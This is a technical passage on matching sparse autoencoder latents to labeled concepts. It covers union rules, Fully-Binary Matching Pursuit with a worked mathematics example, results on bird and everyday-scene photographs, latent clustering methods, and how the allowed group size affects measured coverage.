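Fitting a k-sparse probe means learning how to combine the chosen latents. The *union rule* fixes the combination in advance: a group fires on an input whenever at least one of its latents fires. For a group S,

union(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > 0 for at least one latent i in S, and 0 otherwise

If each activation counts only as on (1) or off (0), a union is the same as a probe on its latents with every weight set to 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The labels are used only to choose the latents, because a union has no other parameters to fit.

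### What a union can and cannot express

A union can't use negative evidence. In the earlier example with five programming languages, a union of the four latents fires on every file except those in the fifth language, which are the files it should detect. The union rule therefore prevents one easy way of wrongly crediting latents with a concept that has no latent.

Taking a union also discards how strongly each latent fires, so weak activations on the wrong inputs, like those of the Arabic latent, count as false alarms. One could give each latent a higher cut-off, but a cut-off chosen using the labels is again a fitted parameter.

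Adding a latent to a union can only add firings, so neither example recall nor the number of false alarms ever falls as the group grows. If no two members fire on the same input, the union's example recall is the sum of theirs, and its precision is the average of theirs, weighted by how often each fires. A union of near-duplicates does worse. Suppose three latents fire on the same 400 positive inputs, and each also has 20 false alarms that the others don't share. Each latent has a precision of 0.95, but their union has a precision of 0.87 and the same example recall as each latent alone.

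The rule suits a concept that has split into separate parts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as the case where a broad unit in a small dictionary is approximately the union of several narrower, hardly overlapping units in a larger one. When a concept splits this way, the union recovers it almost by construction.

Even then, a union treats its members as interchangeable, and they may not be. For instance, the latents for "the" in different kinds of mathematical text make different nouns more likely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles. Whatever the result, a union can still detect a concept well.

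The rule fails on composition, as the example of the striped breast showed. Adding more latents to the union can't fix this, because it doesn't remove the false alarms the union already has.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 tokens are mathematical and that a dictionary has five latents worth considering. Three respond to algebra, geometry and statistics respectively, and a fourth responds to a single rare word, such as "lemma", which linguists also use. No two of these four fire on the same token. The fifth latent responds to numerals. It fires on 70% of the mathematical tokens in each branch of mathematics, and on 900 non-mathematical tokens where none of the other four fires.

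| Latent | Mathematical tokens | Other tokens | Precision | Example recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 400 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.563 |
| Geometry | 300 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.456 |
| Statistics | 200 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.323 |
| "Lemma" | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
| Numerals | 700 | 900 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.538 |

The best single latent is algebra, with an F1 of 0.563. The union of algebra and geometry has 700 correct firings and 35 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.807. Adding statistics raises the F1 to 0.911, and then adding "lemma" raises it to 0.920. The union of all four fires on 920 of the 1,000 mathematical tokens and has 80 false alarms.

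Someone who didn't know what the latents meant might rank them by F1 and take the top three, which are algebra, numerals and geometry. The F1 of that group is only 0.640. Numerals ranks second because it has high example recall, but most of the mathematical tokens it fires on also activate the subject latents, and it adds 900 false alarms. A good selection procedure has to account for what each latent adds to those already chosen.

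### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues propose such a procedure in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the study with the bird photographs. They adapt matching pursuit, a method for rebuilding a signal from a few elements of a dictionary. Ordinary matching pursuit picks the element most similar to the signal, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. In their version, *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit*, the labels and the latents' activations are all zeros and ones, so logical operations replace addition and subtraction.

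The procedure starts with an empty group and all the concept's positive inputs uncovered. Each round has four steps:

1. Compare every latent's firings with the uncovered positives, and pick the latent with the highest F-beta score.
2. Form the union of the group and this latent.
3. Compute the union's F1 on the full set of labels. If it is no higher than before, discard the latent and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the latent, mark the positives on which it fires as covered, and start another round unless the group has reached the maximum size k.

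The F-beta score is a version of F1 that can favor precision or recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × example recall / (β² × precision + example recall)

With β = 1, Fβ is the ordinary F1 score, and a smaller β gives more weight to precision. Klotz and colleagues use β = 0.5 by default. They reason that a single latent doesn't need high recall if others will be added to the group.

The next table shows a run on the mathematics example with β = 0.5. The middle columns give each latent's score on the uncovered positives, with the chosen latent's score in bold.

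| Round | Uncovered | Algebra | Geometry | Statistics | "Lemma" | Numerals | F1 of the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | **0.746** | 0.664 | 0.510 | 0.091 | 0.473 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 600 | 0 | **0.806** | 0.641 | 0.143 | 0.300 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 300 | 0 | 0 | **0.794** | 0.250 | 0.157 | 0.911 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.500** | 0.054 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.043** | 0.660 |

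In round 5, only the numerals latent still fires on any uncovered token. Adding it would lower the F1 from 0.920 to 0.660, so the procedure discards it and returns the four latents already chosen. With a maximum group size of three, the procedure would have stopped after round 3.

The score for numerals falls from round to round because the selection step counts a firing on an already covered token as an error. This is stricter than necessary, since such a firing doesn't make the union any worse. The rule favors latents that don't overlap, which works well when latents partition a concept. When a concept is covered by overlapping latents, as with the months of the year, the procedure may skip a useful latent because it overlaps with one already chosen.

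The choice of β matters more if numerals has 700 false alarms instead of 900. Its F1 is then 0.583, higher than that of algebra, so with β = 1 the procedure picks numerals first, and those 700 false alarms stay in the union. The procedure then adds the other four latents, each of which raises the F1 a little, and finishes at 0.708. With β = 0.5, it still starts with algebra and finishes at 0.920.

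Klotz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the bird attributes. With β = 1, the first latent gave a fairly high F1, but the scores soon stopped rising. Smaller values of β required larger groups to reach the same F1, but their final scores tended to be higher.

The stopping rule is lenient. Suppose the union has an F1 of F, and a share p of the firings that a new latent would add are correct. From the definition of F1, adding the latent raises the score exactly when

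p > F / 2

F is never above 1, so a latent that is right on more than half of its new firings is always added, however few they are. The "lemma" latent is right on 20 of 25, or 0.8, and the threshold in round 4 is 0.456. Adding it raises F by only 0.009, which a stricter stopping rule would exclude. A concept with many absorbed words could gain many latents that each add this little, so the size of the group is a poor measure of how far the concept has split.

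The result isn't always the best possible group either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which builds a sparse autoencoder around ordinary matching pursuit, notes that the method is greedy and does not guarantee an optimal solution. The binary version can also miss the best group. Suppose a concept has 100 positives, and one latent covers the first 50, another the last 50, and a third the middle 60, all with no false positives. The procedure picks the third latent first and then needs both of the others to cover every positive. If k is 2, it ends with an F1 of 0.89, although the two latents that cover 50 positives each would have reached 1 together.

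Concepts that require several properties at once are a bigger problem. Klotz and colleagues motivate using groups with the example of "striped belly", which a dictionary might split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly. But their procedure combines latents with OR, and this concept requires AND. With the earlier numbers for the striped breast, the procedure picks the stripes latent, finds no uncovered positives, and stops with an F1 of 0.40. Requiring both latents would give 0.59.

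The same weakness may explain one of the failures in the paper. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched group were labeled negative because the orange was on the bird's underside. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the latents capture the color but not its place on the body. Adding a latent for upperparts to the union, if the dictionary had one, would have made the problem worse.

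(Circulating copies of the paper show an AND in the formula for its overall score. Klotz and colleagues presumably mean OR, since the algorithm and the later tests use OR. With AND, the four mathematics latents would score zero, because they never fire together.)

### Results on labeled photographs

Klotz and colleagues tried the procedure on two collections of photographs. CUB has labels for 312 attributes of birds, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vector that each of two existing vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, produces for an image. They used four autoencoder designs and six widths, from 128 to 4,096 latents. For each concept, they compared the best single latent with groups of up to three latents.

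Their score is the F1 of the matched latent or group, averaged over all concepts. Unlike coverage, it has no threshold that a concept must pass. A rise in the average could come from a few concepts that improve a lot or from many that improve slightly.

Groups scored higher than single latents for all four designs, on both datasets and with both vision models, and selection with β = 0.5 usually did best. Part of this advantage comes from using the same labels to choose a group and to score it. With β = 1, the first pick is the best single latent, and the procedure adds another latent only if F1 rises. The group's raw score therefore can't be lower than the single latent's, even if the added latents match the labels only by luck.

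To allow for luck, Klotz and colleagues also matched concepts to untrained sparse autoencoders, which have random weights. The untrained scores rose steadily as the width went from 128 to 4,096, on both datasets and with both vision models, for single latents as well as groups. A wide dictionary simply offers more latents, some of which will happen to agree with the labels, and larger groups give luck more room still. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary from that of the trained one, using the same matching procedure for both:

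corrected score = score of the trained dictionary − score of an untrained dictionary

The subtraction removes the advantage of merely being allowed to combine latents, since the untrained dictionary can combine them too. Groups still scored higher than single latents after the correction, which is much better evidence than the raw scores that concepts are spread over several latents. The correction may even subtract too much, because an untrained encoder still receives the vision model's output, and some of its matches could reflect real information about the image.

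The effect of width depended on the autoencoder design. For the JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a firing threshold for each latent, the corrected single-latent score on CUB with CLIP slowly fell as the dictionary grew. The corrected group score dipped at 256 latents and then rose up to 4,096, as one would expect from feature splitting. The group scores of two other designs peaked at 256 and 512 latents and then declined. Those two also reconstructed new CUB images less well at larger widths, which suggests overfitting, so their decline isn't evidence for or against splitting. On CUB, every dictionary scored well below dense probes trained on the vision model's output.

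Klotz and colleagues raised the maximum to 20 latents for one dictionary trained on CLIP's output for CUB, to see how many the procedure would choose. It chose at most five for half of the 312 attributes, and more than ten for very few. They suggest that the dictionary hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many. That seems sensible, although the lenient stopping rule could also produce a large group for a concept that three or four latents cover well.

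They used at most three latents per attribute because the corrected scores level off beyond three. Without this limit, about half of the attributes would have taken more than five latents, so the later ones must add either very little or no more than they would in an untrained dictionary.

Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which greedily chooses latents one after another, scored much higher at larger group sizes than the naive method of taking the union of the k latents with the highest individual F1. For Matryoshka autoencoders trained on CLIP's output for COCO, the naive top ten had a corrected score of 0.08 at a width of 256 and 0.16 at a width of 2,048. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit reached 0.34 and 0.40 with the same limit of ten. Part of the difference arises because the naive method has to use all ten latents, while the greedy one can stop early.

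Klotz and colleagues also tested whether ignoring the strength of activations worsens the results. They compared their procedure with a form of matching pursuit that uses the raw activations and gives each latent a nonnegative weight. On COCO this alternative was competitive at small and moderate widths, but on CUB its corrected scores stayed close to zero. Matching pursuit selects latents whose weighted sum approximates the labels, whereas a k-sparse probe learns to separate positives from negatives, so the comparison doesn't show whether a union is better than a probe on the same latents.

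A union can match the labels for the wrong reason. For "sports ball" in COCO, the photographs that most strongly activated one matched latent were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball and no ball label. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object, and kept 2,933 pairs for CUB and 2,534 for COCO. A good union should activate when an edit adds its concept and stop activating when an edit removes it.

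Wide dictionaries often matched the labels better without responding more to these edits. With TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each image, matching scores on CUB with CLIP rose up to a width of 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO with CLIP, three of the four designs responded less at the largest widths even though they matched the labels better. The decline was milder with DINOv2. In several of these comparisons, the response declined less for groups than for single latents, so the decline seems to be due more to the width of the dictionary than to the use of unions.

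The edited pairs also test how stable the groups are. For attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone, the matched group switched on or off 12% of the time on COCO and 21% of the time on CUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but a group that switches in a fifth of cases when its concept hasn't changed, as on CUB, is not a very stable detector. Some of the switching may come from imperfect edits, since a blind check rejected about a tenth of the CUB pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

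### When other concepts are present

A group matched to mathematics is less useful if its latents stop activating whenever a mathematical text is also about money. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, examined this kind of stability for whole sets of active latents. If latents combined like items in a bag, the set active for "yellow shovel" would be the union of the sets active for "yellow" and "shovel".

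In artificial data, the latents active for a pair of features are roughly the union of the latents active for each feature alone. Bolik and colleagues generated activations by adding up known feature directions, each present on a random fifth of the inputs, and trained sparse autoencoders on these activations. They then presented features singly and in pairs, and compared the latents active for each pair with that union. With up to 100 features in a 50-dimensional space, three measures of agreement were typically between 0.8 and 1.

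They repeated the test with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features. Agreement was poor when the dictionary had far fewer latents than features, and it improved sharply as the two numbers got closer. With 5,000 features, agreement was already good for some dictionaries with fewer than 5,000 latents, so it doesn't seem to require a separate latent for every feature. However, the features in these data occur independently, while real concepts often imply each other, which is the condition for absorption.

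The results were very different in language models. Bolik and colleagues built 200 series of phrases, each starting with a noun in the sentence "This is a …" and adding up to five compatible adjectives before it. They recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun without adjectives were inactive on it in the longer phrase. This share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The first adjective usually had the largest effect. The broad pattern was the same in models from GPT-2 Small to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

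Bolik and colleagues conclude that neither absorption nor interference fully explains the losses. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are less prone to absorption, showed broadly the same losses as other designs. Interference can occur because decoder directions are not exactly at right angles, so adding one concept can disturb the latents of another. When the team added random decoder directions to the activation for a bare noun, they saw losses of a similar size in some layers, but the pattern across layers and models didn't match.

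Some of the missing latents had been active in earlier layers. The researchers tested this by applying the autoencoder from the layer where a latent was missing to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the missing latents were active in this test. The model may therefore have already used the information, and a group of latents from a single layer can miss a concept that the model represented in an earlier one.

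Some designs make such losses unavoidable. If the number of active latents is fixed, a new latent can fire only when another one stops. The TopK dictionaries in the photograph study work this way, with 32 active latents per image. In a crowded street scene, the latents for "umbrella" compete for those 32 places with the latents for everything else in the picture.

The 20% to 60% figure probably overstates the share of latents that a group matched to a concept would lose, because it includes every latent active on the noun, even those unrelated to shovels. In the bare phrase, the noun directly follows "a", and a latent that tracks this should stop activating once an adjective separates them. Such latents might also explain why the first adjective had the largest effect. Bolik and colleagues found that automatic descriptions fitted the lost latents slightly less well than the surviving ones,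 but the difference was small compared with the spread of the scores. A direct test would first match a group to "shovel" and then count how often every latent in the group stops activating.

The loss for a group also depends on how much its members overlap. If, for example, each latent has a 40% chance of no longer firing when an adjective is added, and only one member fires on each positive input, as in a clean partition, the group misses 40% of the inputs it used to catch, unless another member starts firing. If two members fire on each input and stop firing independently, the group misses 16%. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit favors members that don't overlap, so the groups it picks have little of this redundancy.

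A score computed on ordinary text or photographs already includes such losses, because concepts occur together in that data and the score counts a miss whenever the group fails to fire on an example of its concept. Short, uniform prompts don't capture these losses, so a group chosen on sentences like "This is a shovel" could have perfect example recall on those sentences and still miss many mentions of shovels in a novel.

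## Clusters of latents formed before matching

A k-sparse probe and a fitted union both use a concept's labels to choose the latents in its group. A researcher can instead cluster the latents without labels, then compare the concept with whole clusters. If latents for algebra, geometry and statistics share a cluster, the researcher scores mathematics against the whole cluster, including any latents that don't belong there. The researcher still uses the labels to pick the matching cluster, usually the one with the highest F1, but not to add useful latents to it or remove harmful ones.

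### A precedent in BERT

Researchers compared ready-made clusters with labeled concepts before sparse autoencoders became popular. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered the representations of about 210,000 words in context from BERT, an early Google language model. Each cluster was therefore a set of word occurrences rather than latents. The method starts with each occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least variance, until 1,000 remain.

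Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as aligned with a concept if 90% of its words carried the concept's label. In BERT's last layer, 30% of the clusters aligned with a part-of-speech tag and 23% with a pattern of capitalization. This rule requires high precision but no minimum example recall. For example, a cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and another of decimal numbers used for money both aligned with the tag for cardinal numbers. The 30% therefore doesn't show how many of the tags BERT had captured as a whole. It also depends on how fine the labels are. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine coarse ones, the share of the same clusters that aligned rose to 50%.

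Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters and found 243 of them meaningful. Some of the meaningful clusters, such as separate ones for land, sea and flying animals, had no counterpart in the standard lists.

### Similar decoder directions

The simplest way to cluster latents uses only their decoder directions. A researcher computes the cosine similarity of every pair, links the pairs above a cut-off, and treats each connected set as a cluster. Spectral clustering instead divides the network of similarities into a chosen number of clusters.

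*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) applies spectral clustering to about 25,000 latents for GPT-2 Small. Spectral clustering proved difficult with 65,536 latents for Mistral-7B, so the paper instead links each of those latents to its nearest neighbours and drops the weak links, which gives roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. The clusters include the ring of months and a similar ring for the days of the week.

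To compute the output of a cluster C, one runs the sparse autoencoder as usual and keeps only the contributions of its members:

r(x) = sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢ over all latents i in C

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses such cluster-specific reconstructions to look for subspaces. The length of r(x) can serve as the cluster's activation. For a yes-or-no answer, one can count the cluster as active if any of its latents is active.

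Grouping latents by decoder similarity works best for near-duplicates that tile a feature. Dalili and Mahdavi linked Mistral latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and used spectral clustering for GPT-2 Small. For each cluster of more than three latents, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance among its decoder directions. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per dimension in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2, so the latents in a typical cluster are partly redundant, as expected if they tile a feature.

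Linking can also put dissimilar latents in the same cluster. A cosine threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so if latent A just meets the threshold with B, and B with C, then A and C may be 120 degrees apart and still share a cluster.

The more serious problem is a concept whose parts point in different directions. Suppose each part's decoder direction has a component c along a shared concept direction, and the remainders are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of any two parts is then c², so each part needs a c of at least 0.71 to pass a cut-off of 0.5. For the "short" latent and the "starts with S" probe, c was 0.12. Two word latents with the same c would have a similarity of about 0.014, which is hard to tell from chance.

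In a similar case, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes the latent that best detects each of 23 prefixes beginning with the letter a and compares the latents' decoder directions. The median cosine similarity is 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The selection had no minimum F1, so some of these latents may be poor detectors, and the wider dictionary also has more latents active at once. Even so, no sensible similarity cut-off would group these latents into a cluster for the letter a.

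Latents with related meanings can also have dissimilar decoder directions. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a search for latents related to a wedding latent in an early dictionary for a Gemma model. Searching by decoder direction found latents for parents and siblings. Searching by effect on the model found latents for wedding invitations, ceremonies, and the bride and groom, which the first search had missed. This is one example, and the researchers judged by eye which latents belonged. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports a case more favorable to grouping by direction, in which 36 latents with similar directions all concern wars, pandemics and other disasters, but it warns that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

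### Latents that fire together

A second method clusters latents that tend to fire on the same inputs. A common measure of this overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. A cluster's activation can again be a union or a summed contribution. This method sometimes finds clusters that can't be recovered from the decoder directions, as in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024).

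The more cleanly latents divide a concept, the less often they fire together, so grouping them by joint firing fails when they don't overlap at all. In the worked example about mathematics, no token activates both the algebra latent and the geometry latent, so their Jaccard similarity is zero.

A general latent that overlaps with every part could hold the cluster together. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks for families of this kind. It counts how often each pair of latents fires together, adjusts for how often each fires overall, and keeps the strong links. The children in a family fire together with their parent, the general latent, but rarely with one another. To score a whole family, the researchers sampled texts that strongly activate its children and asked a language model to predict which other texts would activate the family.

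But a concept that has split completely has no parent latent, and another latent may link its parts instead. In the mathematics example, the numerals latent fires on 67% of the tokens that activate the algebra latent, 67% for geometry, 58% for statistics and 56% for "lemma". A rule that links two latents when they share at least half of the rarer one's firings would join all five through numerals. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit rejected this group because numerals lowers the F1 of the union so much.

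Counting how often latents fire together in whole documents, instead of on single tokens, would help link algebra latents to geometry latents, because a textbook often covers both subjects. But it would also link them to latents for everything else that is common in textbooks, such as exercises and chapter headings.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* proposes combining cosine and Jaccard similarity, for example by taking the larger of the two. This would catch parts that are similar by either measure but still miss those that differ on both. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two similarities can vary independently. Even when reconstruction is perfect, two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have decoder directions at right angles.

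### A second autoencoder trained on the first

Clustering methods usually put each latent in one cluster, but a latent for Einstein could reasonably belong with both scientists and Germany. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, allow for this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This second autoencoder, called a *meta-SAE*, reconstructs each latent's direction from about four active *meta-latents*. The Einstein direction breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

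All the latents whose directions use a given meta-latent form a cluster, and clusters may overlap. The decoder equation suggests how to compute a cluster's activation. If latent i uses meta-latent j with strength Mᵢⱼ, then the total amount of meta-latent j in the reconstruction of an input x is

gⱼ(x) = f₁(x)M₁ⱼ + f₂(x)M₂ⱼ + … + fₘ(x)Mₘⱼ

These weights don't depend on labels. However, Leask and colleagues used meta-SAEs to show that latents can be decomposed, and did not match the clusters to labeled concepts.

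A meta-SAE can find a shared component that is too small for a cosine cut-off to detect, but it will miss one that adds too little to the reconstruction. In a direction like that of "short", the spelling component accounts for 0.12², or 1.4%, of the squared length. With only about four meta-latents to use for each direction, the meta-SAE would probably leave that component out.

### A hierarchy built into the dictionary

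The methods so far look for clusters in a finished dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds them in during training. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent in a higher layer to a parent in a lower one, or to an imaginary root that places no restriction on it. A latent with a real parent is set to zero unless that parent is active. As in Matryoshka autoencoders, the lower layers must reconstruct the input without the higher ones. Training periodically moves inactive children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

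Under these rules, a child never fires without its parent, so the union of a parent and all its descendants fires exactly when the parent does. Crediting mathematics to the whole family is then the same as crediting it to the parent alone. But this works only if training produces a latent for mathematics, because otherwise the algebra and geometry latents have no common parent.

Earlier work identified parents after training by *activation coverage*, the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires. Cao and colleagues show that this method produces false families. One latent in their study has no discernible meaning but fires on 20% of tokens, so it covers most of the more specific latents. Another responds to words for time, such as "today" and "morning". It fully covers a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it also fires weakly on those words.

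They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to predict when the child fires and treat the probe's weights as the true direction of the child's concept. This requires no human labels. Both the parent's and the child's decoder directions must align well with the probe, but they need not be similar to each other. In pairs with full activation coverage, their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.044 in a two-layer tree and 0.060 in an ordinary TopK dictionary, so a cut-off on decoder similarity would separate most parents from their children.

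Cao and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents and 32 to 80 active per token. On the benchmark tests for splitting and absorption, the trees did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders and better than TopK. With 6,144 latents the trees did better than Matryoshka, and with 49,152 they did about the same. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, as members of a partition should, so clustering by joint firing would not group them.

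The trees also contained many more pairs that meet the second condition. This result is less independent because Cao and colleagues designed the loss to produce such pairs. Some pairs in the trees still violate the condition, and the rigid structure leaves more latents permanently inactive than other designs do.

### Subspaces as units

Dalili and Mahdavi's *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* makes the group the unit of the dictionary. The network has K groups, and group j has r encoder rows, Eⱼ, and r decoder directions, Dⱼ. For an activation a, group j computes r numbers, pⱼ = Eⱼa. Only the s groups whose pⱼ has the largest norm (the square root of the summed squares) stay active, and the output is the sum of Dⱼpⱼ over those groups. A group's activation can be measured as the norm of pⱼ or of Dⱼpⱼ. The method does not penalize individual numbers within a group, so training no longer rewards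 adding intermediate directions. A further penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

In the main test on GPT-2 Small, every design had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active numbers per token. The subspace dictionary had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. The table gives absorption in percent, averaged over three training runs. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents. *Mean* absorption is a score of the form A / (A + M), as in SAEBench, and *full* absorption is the share of inputs on which all the main latents are inactive and another latent is active in their place.

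| Absorption (%) | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| First letters, full | 22.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| Concept families, mean | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Concept families, full | 25.0 | 29.6 | 25.2 | 10.9 |

The ten concept families include weekdays, months, colors and countries. The advantage on these families held at every sparsity tested with this width, but it was less consistent on first letters. With 60 active numbers, mean absorption was 9.1% for BatchTopK and 10.7% for the subspace dictionary.

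Replacing activations in the model with this design's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance on the paper's scale, compared with 99.6% or more for the other designs. Automatic descriptions also predicted activity less accurately for groups (83.2%) than for single latents (86% to 88%).

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured splitting directly on artificial data with known features. For features with 16 dimensions, a TopK dictionary with 64 active latents used about 32 latents per feature. With 32 active latents, it used about 647 per feature, but these captured only 47% of the variance within the feature, so the dictionary also failed to reconstruct it. Subspace dictionaries with the same numbers of active directions used 1.2 groups per feature when the groups had width 16 and 2.1 when they had width 8.

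### One unit or six

These comparisons depend on what counts as a unit. For a one-dimensional feature, the TopK dictionary used two latents and the subspace dictionary used one group. But that group has 16 directions, so the subspace dictionary used more units if each direction counts as one. For a 16-dimensional feature, the subspace dictionary used 1.2 groups, or about 19 directions, which is still fewer than the TopK dictionary's 32 latents.

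In the first-letter absorption test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each coordinate of a group separately. In the family absorption test, they scored a whole group's contribution as one unit, while the other designs got one latent per unit. When they reduced the group width from six to two, mean absorption on families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka score, but on first letters it rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The test doesn't show whether the families need several dimensions or a larger unit is simply easier to credit with a concept.

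In another test, they gave each design the same budget of six directions, chose units that detect a family, such as weekdays, and trained a classifier on those units to predict which member was present. One subspace group reached 86.2%, and up to six BatchTopK latents reached 68.9%. The selection rule put the latents at a disadvantage, because a unit was eligible only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday alone would usually fail that requirement, even though it would help the classifier identify Monday. In the sparsest dictionaries of a related test, raising the budget from 6 to 24 directions didn't change the other designs' scores, presumably because they had no more eligible latents.

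The number of units a subspace counts as should depend on how the researcher reads it. If the researcher uses only the length of the group's output, the group provides a single number and should count as one unit. A chance match is much less likely when choosing from 4,096 groups than from the roughly 3 × 10²³ possible sets of six latents out of 24,576. If a classifier gives each of the six coordinates its own weight, it has the same freedom as a k-sparse probe with k = 6, and the group should count as six.

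A group's length alone is not always enough to identify a concept. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, so its length would detect months imprecisely. A classifier could separate the four categories because they occupy different regions inside the group, but the credit for "month" would then go to a trained combination of six numbers.

### Graded matching

All of these methods end with a yes-or-no decision about membership. Suvorikova and colleagues instead match latents by degree, though they compare one dictionary with another rather than with a list of concepts. They weight each latent by its *energy*, the average of its squared activation, and scale the weights in each dictionary to sum to one. They then use *optimal transport* to move the first dictionary's weights onto the second's with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two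 latents is larger the less their activations overlap. A small extra term spreads the weight over more pairs of latents.

In an idealized split, a general latent in one dictionary corresponds to four parts in the other, each with equal energy. Its activation similarity with each part is only 0.5, so a search for a single counterpart would find four mediocre matches. The transport plan assigns a quarter of the general latent's weight to each part, so the four together receive all of it.

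The match can be better in one direction than in the other. In two small dictionaries trained from different random starts, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 98.75% of its weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. These figures resemble example recall and precision, and one could report both for a graded match between a concept and a cluster.

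These fractions can be misleading because the plan must assign all the weight, even if a latent has no good counterpart. Suvorikova and colleagues suggest also reporting how much weight goes to partners above a minimum similarity. They add that the fractions don't establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the model equally.

### Where the freedom returns

If researchers form clusters first, they can't assemble a group for each concept, but they still have to decide how coarse the clusters should be, and published choices vary. Dalili and Mahdavi used a cosine cut-off of 0.5 for Mistral. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* links latents across dictionaries of different widths, using cut-offs of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploratory analysis. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead sets the number of clusters,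 and runs its method with both 512 and 768. Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 clusters by trial, after two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results.

In the mathematics example, the choice of cut-off can decide whether the concept counts as covered. Suppose that lowering the cut-off first joins algebra and geometry, then adds statistics, and then numerals. The F1 of the best match is 0.563 for algebra alone, then 0.807, 0.911 and 0.659 as the cluster grows. With a threshold of 0.7, mathematics counts as covered at the two middle settings and as missing at the other two. Trying all four and reporting the best would mean using the labels to form the clusters, which forming them before matching is meant to avoid.

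Choosing a separate cut-off for each concept leaves more room to suit that concept than using one cut-off for hundreds. Methods that merge clusters step by step produce a tree, and a researcher might allow a concept to match a cluster at any level of it. For 65,536 latents, the tree contains 65,535 clusters of two or more, compared with the 2,700 or so from the fixed procedure on Mistral. That is still far fewer than the two billion possible pairs of latents, let alone the possible larger groups.

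Choosing the best cluster for a concept also uses the concept's labels, so the cluster should be scored on separate data, as a probe would be. Similarly, the confidence intervals of Suvorikova and colleagues require groups that were set beforehand or chosen on independent data. Dalili and Mahdavi used labeled examples to pick the Mistral group that best detects the names of months, then intervened on separate prompts. Removing the group's component lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing other groups' components lowered it by less than two percentage points. Luck in choosing the group is very unlikely to explain that difference.

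## How the allowed group size raises measured coverage

Probes and fitted unions both need a maximum group size k, and a dictionary's measured coverage can depend heavily on k. In the worked mathematics example, the best union passes an F1 threshold of 0.7 when k is at least 2 and a threshold of 0.9 when k is at least 3. Two studies that use the same dictionary, labels and threshold but different values of k could therefore reach different conclusions about whether mathematics is missing.

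### Coverage as a function of k

Let s(c, S) be the score of a group S on a concept c, such as the F1 of its union, and let τ be the threshold. Then

R(k) = the share of concepts c for which at least one group S of at most k latents has s(c, S) ≥ τ

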